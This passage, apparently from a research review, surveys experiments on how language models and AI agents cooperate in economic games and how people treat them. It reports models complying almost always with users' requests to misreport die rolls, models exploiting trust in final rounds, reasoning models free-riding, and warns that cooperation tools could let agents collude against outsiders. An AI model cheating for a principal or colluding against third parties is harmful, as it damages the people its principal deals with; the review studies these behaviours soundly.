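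Karpus and colleagues' explanation does not fit the Stag Hunt in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, where people cooperated less with ChatGPT even though defecting against a cooperator cost them money. People may both doubt a machine they have never seen act and exploit one that has proved reliable. Exploitation also varies by culture. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) found it in some countries but not in others.

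It is harder to explain why the fair agents did better. They broke about one agreement in ten, so students gained slightly more by defecting against them. A student could expect about 64 points for keeping an agreement and about 76 for breaking it, a difference of 12 instead of 10. A fair agent also couldn't punish a student later, because the two never met again. Wang and colleagues think that fair agents created a norm of cooperation. Students who played with them gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, and these estimates were the strongest predictor of a student's own choices. But students made the estimates after playing, so they may partly have been describing their own behaviour.

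Wang and colleagues also found that human cooperation was highest when agents occasionally broke promises. This does not show that breaking promises increased cooperation, because the experiment varied the agents' whole persona. The fair agents also reasoned and wrote differently from the cooperative ones.

A more basic problem is that the sessions took place in different cities. Among students who knew what their partners were, those paired with humans, cooperative agents or selfish agents played in Kunming in April and May, while those paired with fair agents played in Xi'an in March. The low cooperation with cooperative agents is fairly secure because it comes from a comparison within one city. The fair agents' advantage over the cooperative ones could partly reflect differences between the students in the two cities.

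The other half of the experiment, in which students knew only that their partners might be machines, helps a little, because the sessions with human partners and with fair agents both took place in Xi'an. Cooperation in those sessions differed by only 2 points. With cooperative agents, it was 6 points lower than with humans, a gap that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap was much larger, at 17 points, among students who knew their partners were machines, as one would expect if people exploit kindness more readily when they are sure it comes from a machine. But the sessions with cooperative agents took place in a third city, Taiyuan, so comparing fair with cooperative agents again means comparing different cities.

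### What people ask their agents to do

An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, and people may ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. There were three ways to instruct the machine:

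- **Rules.** The participant specified which number to report for each possible roll.
- **Examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. One was honest, one sometimes exaggerated and one always reported a six.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with a goal. The percentages were similar in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

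Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has clearly told the machine to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Similarly, Anna knows what she has asked for if she tells her agent to book two hours, but if she tells it to get her as much time as possible, it may book the whole morning without her having decided to crowd out Ben.

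The number of options could explain some of the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings put accuracy entirely first, so a person choosing at random would pick it about 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as users of LLMs do. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans, but the agents responded very differently. Many human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Warnings reduced compliance, and the most effective was an explicit ban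 on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. These models are now old, and later ones may respond differently. The refusals still show that a human agent's conscience gives some protection to the people a principal deals with, and that they can lose it when a machine takes over.

Delegation can also make behaviour more cooperative. In Dvorak and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated on behalf of players who delegated to it, whereas people deciding for themselves sometimes defected. Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group contribute towards a shared target, and if they miss it, they all risk losing the money they kept.

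How people give instructions could explain why delegation sometimes leads to cooperation and sometimes to cheating. When people give the machine a goal, it pursues that goal and they need not think about how. When they give no instructions about the game, as in the unpersonalised version of Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, the outcome depends on the model's default behaviour. When they write an explicit rule, they have to face the choice directly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even people who wrote rules for the die-rolling machine were less honest than those who reported for themselves, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

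The stakes differ too. Someone who cheats in the die-rolling task takes money from the researchers and loses nothing, but a selfish player in a collective risk dilemma may cause the whole group to lose money, including themselves. To find out which difference matters more, researchers would need to vary the type of instruction within a single social dilemma.

### Fair or unconditionally kind

In a single encounter, Ben does best against an agent that cooperates whatever he does. In Wang and colleagues' game, such an agent guaranteed its partner at least 70 points. But Anna, the agent's principal, would do badly. When a person cooperates with a cooperative agent instead of defecting, they give up 10 points and the agent's side gains 60. Anna therefore gains far more from an agent that people are willing to cooperate with than Ben loses by cooperating. If she keeps losing because her agent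 gives way, she is likely to replace it with a greedier one, and Ben will lose his advantage.

Reciprocity also does well in experiments with repeated encounters. Harrell and Traeger's tit-for-tat bot increased cooperation with the next person at least as much as their bot that always cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos found that people who could chat before every round cooperated with a mostly reciprocal model as much as with a person. On balance, fair and reciprocal behaviour seems better for people than unconditional kindness, though this conclusion rests more on evidence that people exploit kind machines than on the fair persona's success.

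This does not mean that agents should break promises, because doing so hurt the people who had behaved well. A student who kept an agreement that a fair agent broke got 10 points instead of 70. An agent can protect its principal without deceiving anyone by promising only what it will do and making its cooperation conditional where it can. Anna's agent could offer Ben half the morning, keep to that if he accepts, and refuse to give up her two hours if he demands them all.

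## How cooperative language models are in economic games

Whether Anna's agent offers Ben half the morning depends partly on the model it runs on. Researchers compare models by having them play the same economic games that people play. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the model's opponent is usually another model or a script, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people would fare.

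Older language models often cooperated at least as much as people in experiments, but later models vary far more. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated at least as much as a typical person. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports a similar result for small, older models that anyone can download. When partners changed, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

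### How a game test works

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Each prompt explained the payoffs and the number of rounds in ordinary sentences, listed what both players had done so far, and asked for the next choice. The main Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as Anna and Ben's, and most games lasted ten rounds.

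The prompt labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, because a model might react to the words "cooperate" and "defect" rather than to the payoffs. The letters changed between games and the order of the options changed between rounds, in case a model preferred one letter or the first option. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one game is weak evidence of how it usually plays.

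Some opponents were scripts, so every model faced the same strategies and the models were easier to compare. The 13 scripts for the Prisoner's Dilemma included constant cooperation, constant defection, tit for tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

A model's cooperation rate depends heavily on this choice of opponents. Over ten rounds, a model that played tit for tat would cooperate ten times with a constant cooperator and once with a constant defector, for an average of 55%. A model that always cooperated would average 100%, but the person it represents would get nothing from the games against the defector. A higher cooperation rate is therefore not always better for that person.

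### Cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%

Affonso's cooperation rates combine ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. The table gives the overall rate for seven of the models and how often each cooperated after its partner cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | Opponents | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
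| Claude Opus 4.6 | scripts | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | scripts | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | scripts | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | scripts | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | scripts and models | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | scripts and models | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | scripts and models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

For comparison, Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% for people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. People playing ten rounds would be a better benchmark, since they have more reason to cooperate.

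Nine large models played only against scripts, once per script in each game. The other 16, most of them small, also played each other and themselves, with five repeats of each pairing. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 64% to 79%) comes from 72 games, and the rate for GPT-5 Nano comes from 378.

The models' partners account for some of the differences. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in about 72% of the previous rounds, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku's cooperation rate would have been about 14 percentage points higher, which is nearly half the gap between the two models. This calculation may overcorrect, because a model that cooperates gets more cooperation from partners that play strategies such as tit for tat.

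The first round avoids this problem, since neither player has acted yet. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, Gemini 3 Pro in 87% and GPT-5 Nano in 2%. GPT-5 Nano also rarely cooperated with partners that had just cooperated. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore real, but the order of the models in the middle is less certain.

Most of the models with high cooperation rates reciprocated, as tit for tat does. Affonso divides them into "strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, and "grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Pro, which supposedly forgive less. But the difference between these two models is tiny, since Opus cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini after about 5 of 181. Tit for tat never cooperates straight after a defection, so a low figure does not mean that a model holds a grudge. A better test would be whether the model resumes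 cooperation once its partner does.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, which is the opposite of reciprocating. If Ben had an agent like that, Anna's agent would lose nothing by being greedy.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. The four large Anthropic models ranged only from 69.0% to 71.5%. But OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's six from 8.3% to 56.8%, so the developer is often a poor guide to how cooperative a particular model is.

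### The last round

The models knew they would play ten rounds, so neither player could retaliate against a defection in the tenth. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, according to studies that Affonso cites. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of its final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of its 61 tenth rounds.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models build trust and then exploit it. Both patterns have simpler explanations. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate barely changed between the ninth round (56%) and the tenth (57%), as one would expect if it copied its partner's last move and ignored how many rounds were left. Affonso acknowledges that the models may not apply backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro's late defection is the best plan against tit for tat.

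The agent's behaviour matters more to Ben than the explanation for it. If Anna is about to move out, her agent may use its last booking to take the whole morning, leaving Ben with no delivery. A test that reports only the average over ten rounds would miss this risk. The risk may be smaller when nobody knows which encounter will be the last, as is usual between neighbours.

### Changes from one version to the next

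A model can cooperate much more or much less than its predecessor. Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models.

The OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Comparing models of the same class gives a more mixed picture:

| Class | Cooperation, from older to newer |
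|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Cooperation changed greatly between versions of OpenAI's and Google's models, but with no consistent trend for either company. It fell steeply in OpenAI's small models, while in the full-size ones it dropped and then recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, and its Pro model became less so.

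If a business replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, its agent's share of defections would rise from about 50% to 94%, which is not quite double. Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but that figure is actually the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Near-doubling would matter a great deal to the people dealing with the agent, and the business might update it for unrelated reasons, such as price, without knowing that it had changed how the agent treats others.

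The newest models Affonso tested came out in early 2026 and already have successors. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differ so much that the tested models' cooperation rates are a poor guide to how the current versions behave.

### When the players meet only once

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation in single encounters. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a version of the trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price and the one with the lower price earns more, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

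All the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, often cooperated, doing so about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The neutral labels on the options did not disguise the game. In one reply, Gemini 3 Flash identified it as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma and worked out that defection was the dominant choice.

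Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash played in both experiments. In Affonso's experiment, Claude cooperated in every first round and in 69% of rounds overall, while Gemini cooperated in 57% of rounds. Both models defected when Tewolde and colleagues had them play only once.

Repetition explains much of this, because the other player can't retaliate in a game played only once. Tewolde and colleagues also had the models play repeated games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition raised average payoffs from 1.10 points per round to 1.77, where each player gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate.

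The instructions may explain some of the rest. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own total points, while Affonso's example prompt gives the rules and payoffs but sets no such goal. This could be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32% of Affonso's final rounds, where it had as little to lose by defecting as in a single game. But those rounds followed nine others, so the model may simply have kept reciprocating. Running single games with and without the instruction would show how much it matters.

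Agents at work usually have a goal, given to them by a principal. If Anna tells her agent to get as much time as possible, her request resembles the prompt Tewolde and colleagues used. Köbis and colleagues found that people were especially likely to let a machine cheat when they could give it a goal instead of a rule. A goal set by the principal may therefore lead both the person and the model to act more selfishly.

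### What restored cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then tested repetition and three other changes to the games that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

- **Reputation.** Players met a new partner each round and could see what that partner had done before. In a second version, they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **A mediator.** Players could let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance what it would do.
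- **A contract.** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

Anna and Ben's loading bay shows how the last two work. Suppose a mediator requests two hours for each side if both agents hand it their decision, and the whole morning for an agent that does so alone. If Ben's agent uses the mediator, Anna gets 3 points if her agent uses it too and 1 if her agent requests the whole morning itself. If Ben's agent requests the whole morning itself, Anna gets 1 point either way. Her agent therefore never does worse by using the mediator than by defecting.

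A contract changes the payoffs directly. If any agent that requests the whole morning must give the other 3 points, a lone defector ends up with 2 points instead of 5, and the other agent gets 3 instead of 0. If both defect, the transfers cancel out and each still has 1 point. Cooperation now earns 3 points whatever the other agent does, while defection earns at most 2.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Joint defection counts as 0% and full cooperation as 100%.

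| Mechanism | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 32% | 41% | 17% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | 36% | 10% |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% |

Repetition worked well in pairs but much less well in groups of three. In a group, a player who withholds its contribution to punish one free rider also hurts the other member. A contract avoids this because only the free rider pays.

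Reputation information worked surprisingly poorly. The second version gave players extra information that should have helped them tell a cheat from someone who had refused to help a cheat, but the models did worse with it. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This casts some doubt on whether agents would respond sensibly to customer ratings, though people might still use ratings to choose an agent.

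The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them, so they were able to design workable ones. But the researchers' program enforced whatever the players agreed. Anna and Ben would need the booking system or some other authority to collect the 3 points, and there may be no such authority when agents act for two strangers.

These mechanisms also don't help Carla, who does worse when the two agents cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools could support collusion. They scored only the players' payoffs, so an arrangement that harmed outsiders would have looked like a success.

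### Whether reasoning makes models more selfish

Some models are prompted or trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this makes them less cooperative. The title comes from a debated idea that people's first impulse is to share and that they become more selfish when they stop to think.

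In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a single round of a four-player public goods game. It contributed in 96 of 100 runs without extra reasoning, but in a third of runs when it worked through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

This is a fairly clean comparison because the model stayed the same. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they were not always neutral. In one run, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. A list that ended with fairness might have had a different effect.

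Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Affonso's results include three similar pairs.

| Experiment | Models | Without trained reasoning | With trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado, single Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% |
| | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
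| Affonso, ten games, mostly repeated | Claude Haiku 4.5 and its Thinking version | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Thinking version | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Two of the pairs in single games show a very large drop in cooperation, but none of the pairs in Affonso's games does. In the DeepSeek pair, which appears in both experiments, R1 cooperated slightly less than V3 in single games and slightly more in Affonso's games.

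The number of rounds could explain this. If reasoning helps a model work out which choice earns it the most, it should lead to defection in a game played once and often to cooperation in a repeated one. Tewolde and colleagues found some support for this in the models' written reasoning. With the researchers' mechanisms in place, the models mostly justified cooperation as a way to increase their own payoff.

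The comparison also differs in what counts as "without reasoning", because Affonso's ordinary models usually wrote some text about the game before choosing. That small amount of reasoning would shrink the gap. o1 and GPT-4o also differ in more than reasoning, because OpenAI trained them differently.

Other evidence from 2025 supports Li and Shirado's finding. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that reasoning models became free riders in public goods games. Two of its researchers also worked on the newer paper by Tewolde and colleagues, which cites it but reports results that complicate its conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash defected in single games with reasoning on or off, and the small Qwen model defected too, although it isn't a reasoning model. Reasoning can hardly make a model less cooperative if the model already defects nearly every time.

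Reasoning seems to have made some older, very cooperative models more selfish in games played once. It doesn't explain why recent models defect in those games, and there is little sign that it reduces cooperation in repeated games.

Other details of a test can matter as much. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds the models could see. Without explicit reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however long the history. The same model cooperated only 20% of the time across Affonso's ten games. The games differed, but such a large gap suggests that neither figure is a fixed trait of the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) checks how results for GPT-5.2 and three other models change with the format of the prompt.

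### Mixed groups of models

Agents will often meet agents that run on other models. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated.

Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned an average of 3,932 points. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, each model's behaviour moved towards the other's, but o1 had the stronger influence. Groups with two of each cooperated about 58% of the time at first and less than 50% by the end.

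In a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions while making fewer of its own. This creates a second social dilemma among the people who choose the models. Each might prefer o1 after seeing that it earns more than its groupmates, but if everyone chose it, they would all earn less than if everyone had chosen GPT-4o.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated this kind of switching, starting with equal shares of each model. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied every model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff) and then rescaled the shares to add up to one, so the more profitable models spread. If one model consistently earns 1 point more than another, its share grows by about 10.5% per step relative to the other's and is almost 150 times as large after 50 steps.

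Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the more cooperative models died out, and the gain from cooperation fell from 7% of the maximum to 2%. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the gain rose to 99% or more, because models that failed to cooperate earned less and lost their users. Competition between models can therefore weaken or strengthen cooperation, depending on whether the rules make defectors earn less.

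The simulation had only six competitors (Gemini 3 Flash counted twice, with and without reasoning), and no new ones could enter. The simulated users cared only about payoffs and could tell which model earned the most. Real users may choose an agent for its price or convenience, or keep whichever one came with their phone. Because only the players' payoffs counted, a model that earned more by colluding against people like Carla would have spread just as quickly as one that earned more by treating everyone fairly.

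## Whether a model's social choices transfer from one setting to another

A model that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma is of use to Ben only if it also behaves well when it books a loading bay. Transfer is the extent to which a model's behaviour in one setting predicts or shapes its behaviour in another. Researchers have looked for it in four ways:

- They reword a game or change its numbers, and check whether the model still plays it the same way.
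- They compare a model's behaviour in different games.
- They check whether behaviour in games predicts how well agents do realistic work.
- They train a model in one setting and test it in others.

The training studies give the best evidence of transfer, though most of it concerns honesty and safety rather than cooperation. There is also strong evidence against transfer from rewording, since changing the numbers or the model's role can alter its choices a great deal.

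### Rewording the same game

Researchers noticed early on that an LLM's cooperation depends on how the prompt describes the game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) cites Lorè and Heydari (2024) and Phelps and Russell (2025), among others, for this. Lorè and Heydari had LLMs play several social dilemmas under different framings. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more advanced models often recognised the game and recalled the textbook strategy.

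A new framing can give a player good reasons to choose differently, so it is hard to say how much it should matter. Multiplying every payoff by the same number avoids this problem. If all the points in Anna and Ben's table were a hundred times larger, each choice would be just as good or bad relative to the others, so a player who cares only about points should play the same way.

Han, Huynh and colleagues ran this test on five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). Each model played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself, 10,000 games in all. The payoffs were penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation: 2 each if both players cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and 0 for a lone defector, whose partner got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and told each player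 either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
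| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Tested at only one scale, Grok could have looked like either the least or the most cooperative of the five models, depending on the scale. Chance alone would produce some difference between the highest and lowest rates, but when Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels, the differences were rarely as large as those observed. The models also moved in different directions as the scale changed. The average cooperation rate across all five varied by only 15 percentage points, which hides the 64-point variation in Grok's rate.

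Strangely, with small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues' data do not establish why, but the models may sometimes have read the penalties as rewards. The same numbers would then still make a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the options swapped. Two players who both chose the option that counts as defection would get 6 each, and a player who alone chose the option that counts as cooperation would get 10. A selfish player would choose the second option, and the study would record it as cooperation. If this happened often, some of the cooperation rates actually measure defection. Stating the payoffs as gains would show whether it did.

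The Arabic and Chinese prompts can lead a model to make this mistake, because they list penalties but tell the model to maximise a reward. This makes the study's findings on language hard to interpret. Each model was about twice as sensitive to scale in its most sensitive language as in its least sensitive, out of five languages, and four of the models were most sensitive in English. Han and colleagues attribute these differences to the prompts as written, not to the languages or cultures behind them.

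A model's role in a game can affect its choices as much as the payoffs do. Cook and colleagues had open models divide a sum of money in a version of the dictator game. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% of the money when it advised the player, 29% when the prompt addressed it as the player, and 51% when the prompt described the game from outside and then asked it to be "Player A". Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% as an adviser and about 45% in the other two roles. Other models hardly changed. OLMo 2 always offered about half, and Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

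An agent working for Anna is in some ways closer to the adviser than to the player, because the money or time it gives away is hers. A test that casts the model as the player may therefore overstate how generous it will be on her behalf. Being less generous in her case could be appropriate, since a human agent also has less right to give away a client's money than their own.

When Cook and colleagues disguised the decision as a currency exchange, the models chose more selfishly. Detailed personas, such as a secretary from Georgia, had less influence.

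Some changes make little difference. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the size of the sum hardly affected the share that models offered. Kumar and colleagues gave 41 models two versions of the instructions for their games. On a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is what selfish players would choose, the average difference between the versions was 0.007. Neither version made the models noticeably more cooperative overall, but individual models may still have shifted a lot in opposite directions, which the average would hide, as it did in Han and colleagues' study.

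### From one game to another

The most direct test would be to rank models by how cooperative they are in each game and compare the rankings. Kumar and colleagues have released data on 41 models in six games that would allow this. Their descriptions of individual models suggest that the rankings would sometimes differ.

Two of the six games show why. In the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. They all do best if everyone chooses 10. In the common-pool game, each of ten players can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The remaining tokens are tripled and shared equally, so the group does best if nobody takes any.

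Some small models, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose an effort close to 10 in the first game, which was highly cooperative, and took close to 10 tokens in the second, which was as greedy as possible. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 chose efforts between about 6 and 9.5 and took only 4 to 5 tokens. The small models therefore look more cooperative than the larger ones in the first game and less cooperative in the second. They may have favoured large numbers, which would have little to do with how they treat others.

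Even within one game, a model's single decisions can be a poor guide to how it behaves over many rounds. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of small open models at different stages of training. In the second stage, a model learns from example answers, and in the third, it learns from preferences or rewards. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everybody benefits if at least one player gives up some of its own payoff. Third-stage models volunteered 2.7 percentage points more often than second-stage ones in single decisions, but 7.3 points less often over 200 rounds with copies of themselves. The difference between the two stages shifted in this direction in all seven families.

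Public goods games showed a similar pattern on average, with a lead of 8.6 points in single decisions and a deficit of 0.8 points in repeated play, but results varied widely between model families. Anna might therefore choose the version that is more generous in a one-off test, then find that it gets on worse with Ben over many Saturdays.

Models' scores on tests of other desirable behaviour are also only weakly related. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared the scores of OpenAI models on many tests of honesty, safety and obedience to rules. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. That is higher than chance would produce, and some groups of tests agreed much more closely. None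 of the tests involved economic games, so the result is only weak evidence about cooperation.

#### What models say about their own altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with their choices. Each model rated itself on 15 statements and then made 17 forced choices, three times over, such as whether to keep $10 or split it with a stranger. The average self-rating was 77.5%, while the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

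Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, but the two percentages behind this conclusion measure different things. The first, 77.5%, is an average self-rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage. The second is a share of actual choices. Rating oneself 5.65 out of 7 for altruism is not the same as predicting that one will choose altruistically 77.5% of the time. Andric also framed the forced choices as advice to a friend, and Cook and colleagues found that some models became much less generous when they were put in the role of adviser.

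The correlation between the two measures is more informative because it does not depend on the scales matching. It was 0.36 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.66), so models that rate themselves as more altruistic may choose somewhat more altruistically, but the sample is too small to be sure. Some models' self-ratings were far above or below their actual rate of altruistic choices. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% and chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B rated itself at 45% and chose it 62% of the time.

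### From games to teamwork

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour in games predicts its behaviour in realistic work. After playing the six games, the same 41 open models worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and did not include the large commercial models.

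#### The six games

Besides the weakest-link and common-pool games, the models played a public goods game, a collective risk game with a shared target, and a second common-pool game in which players could pay to punish members of their own group. The sixth was the O-Ring game, named after the faulty part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It was the most consistent predictor.

Ten players in two teams of five share a pool of 200 units. Each player takes *w* units, from 0 to 10, and pays 1 point per unit. A team's output is

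1000 × (share of the pool left) × (*w*₁ / 10) × (*w*₂ / 10) × … × (*w*₅ / 10).

Every player receives 20 points if both teams produce at least 50, so a player's payoff is 20 − *w* if both teams succeed and −*w* if either fails. Because the five amounts are multiplied together, one player who takes nothing reduces the team's output to zero.

| Everyone takes | Output of each team | Payoff per player |
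|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

The best plan is for everyone to take 6. If one player takes less, their team falls short and nobody on either team receives the 20 points. A player who takes more wastes units, including their own points.

#### The scientific reports

Four teams worked in sequence on each report to prepare the data, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write up the results. Each team had two or three agents, and all four teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10. The data were artificial, so the researchers knew the right answers. The tasks included detecting faults in industrial sensors and identifying which patients respond to a treatment.

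Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 simulations under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. A second LLM's scores correlated well with GPT-5.4 mini's for quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less well for accuracy (0.59).

#### The statistical model

A model's average in a game is an imperfect measure of its usual behaviour, because it comes from a limited number of runs. The analysis therefore has two levels. At the first, it treats the observed average as the model's true tendency plus random error. At the second, it predicts each report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

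score = *α* + *β* × (tendencies in the six games) + *γ* × (conditions) + *δ* × (abilities) + error

Each game has its own *β*, which is the change in score associated with a tendency one standard deviation higher, all else equal. The controls for conditions include the task, the budget and team size. The controls for ability include scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, the model's size, and whether it was a reasoning version. More capable models might do well both in games and at science, so without these controls the games could seem to predict teamwork when they only measured ability.

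| A higher value in the game means | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger contributions in the collective risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More units taken in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken from the common pool, with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
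| Larger contributions to the group in the public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

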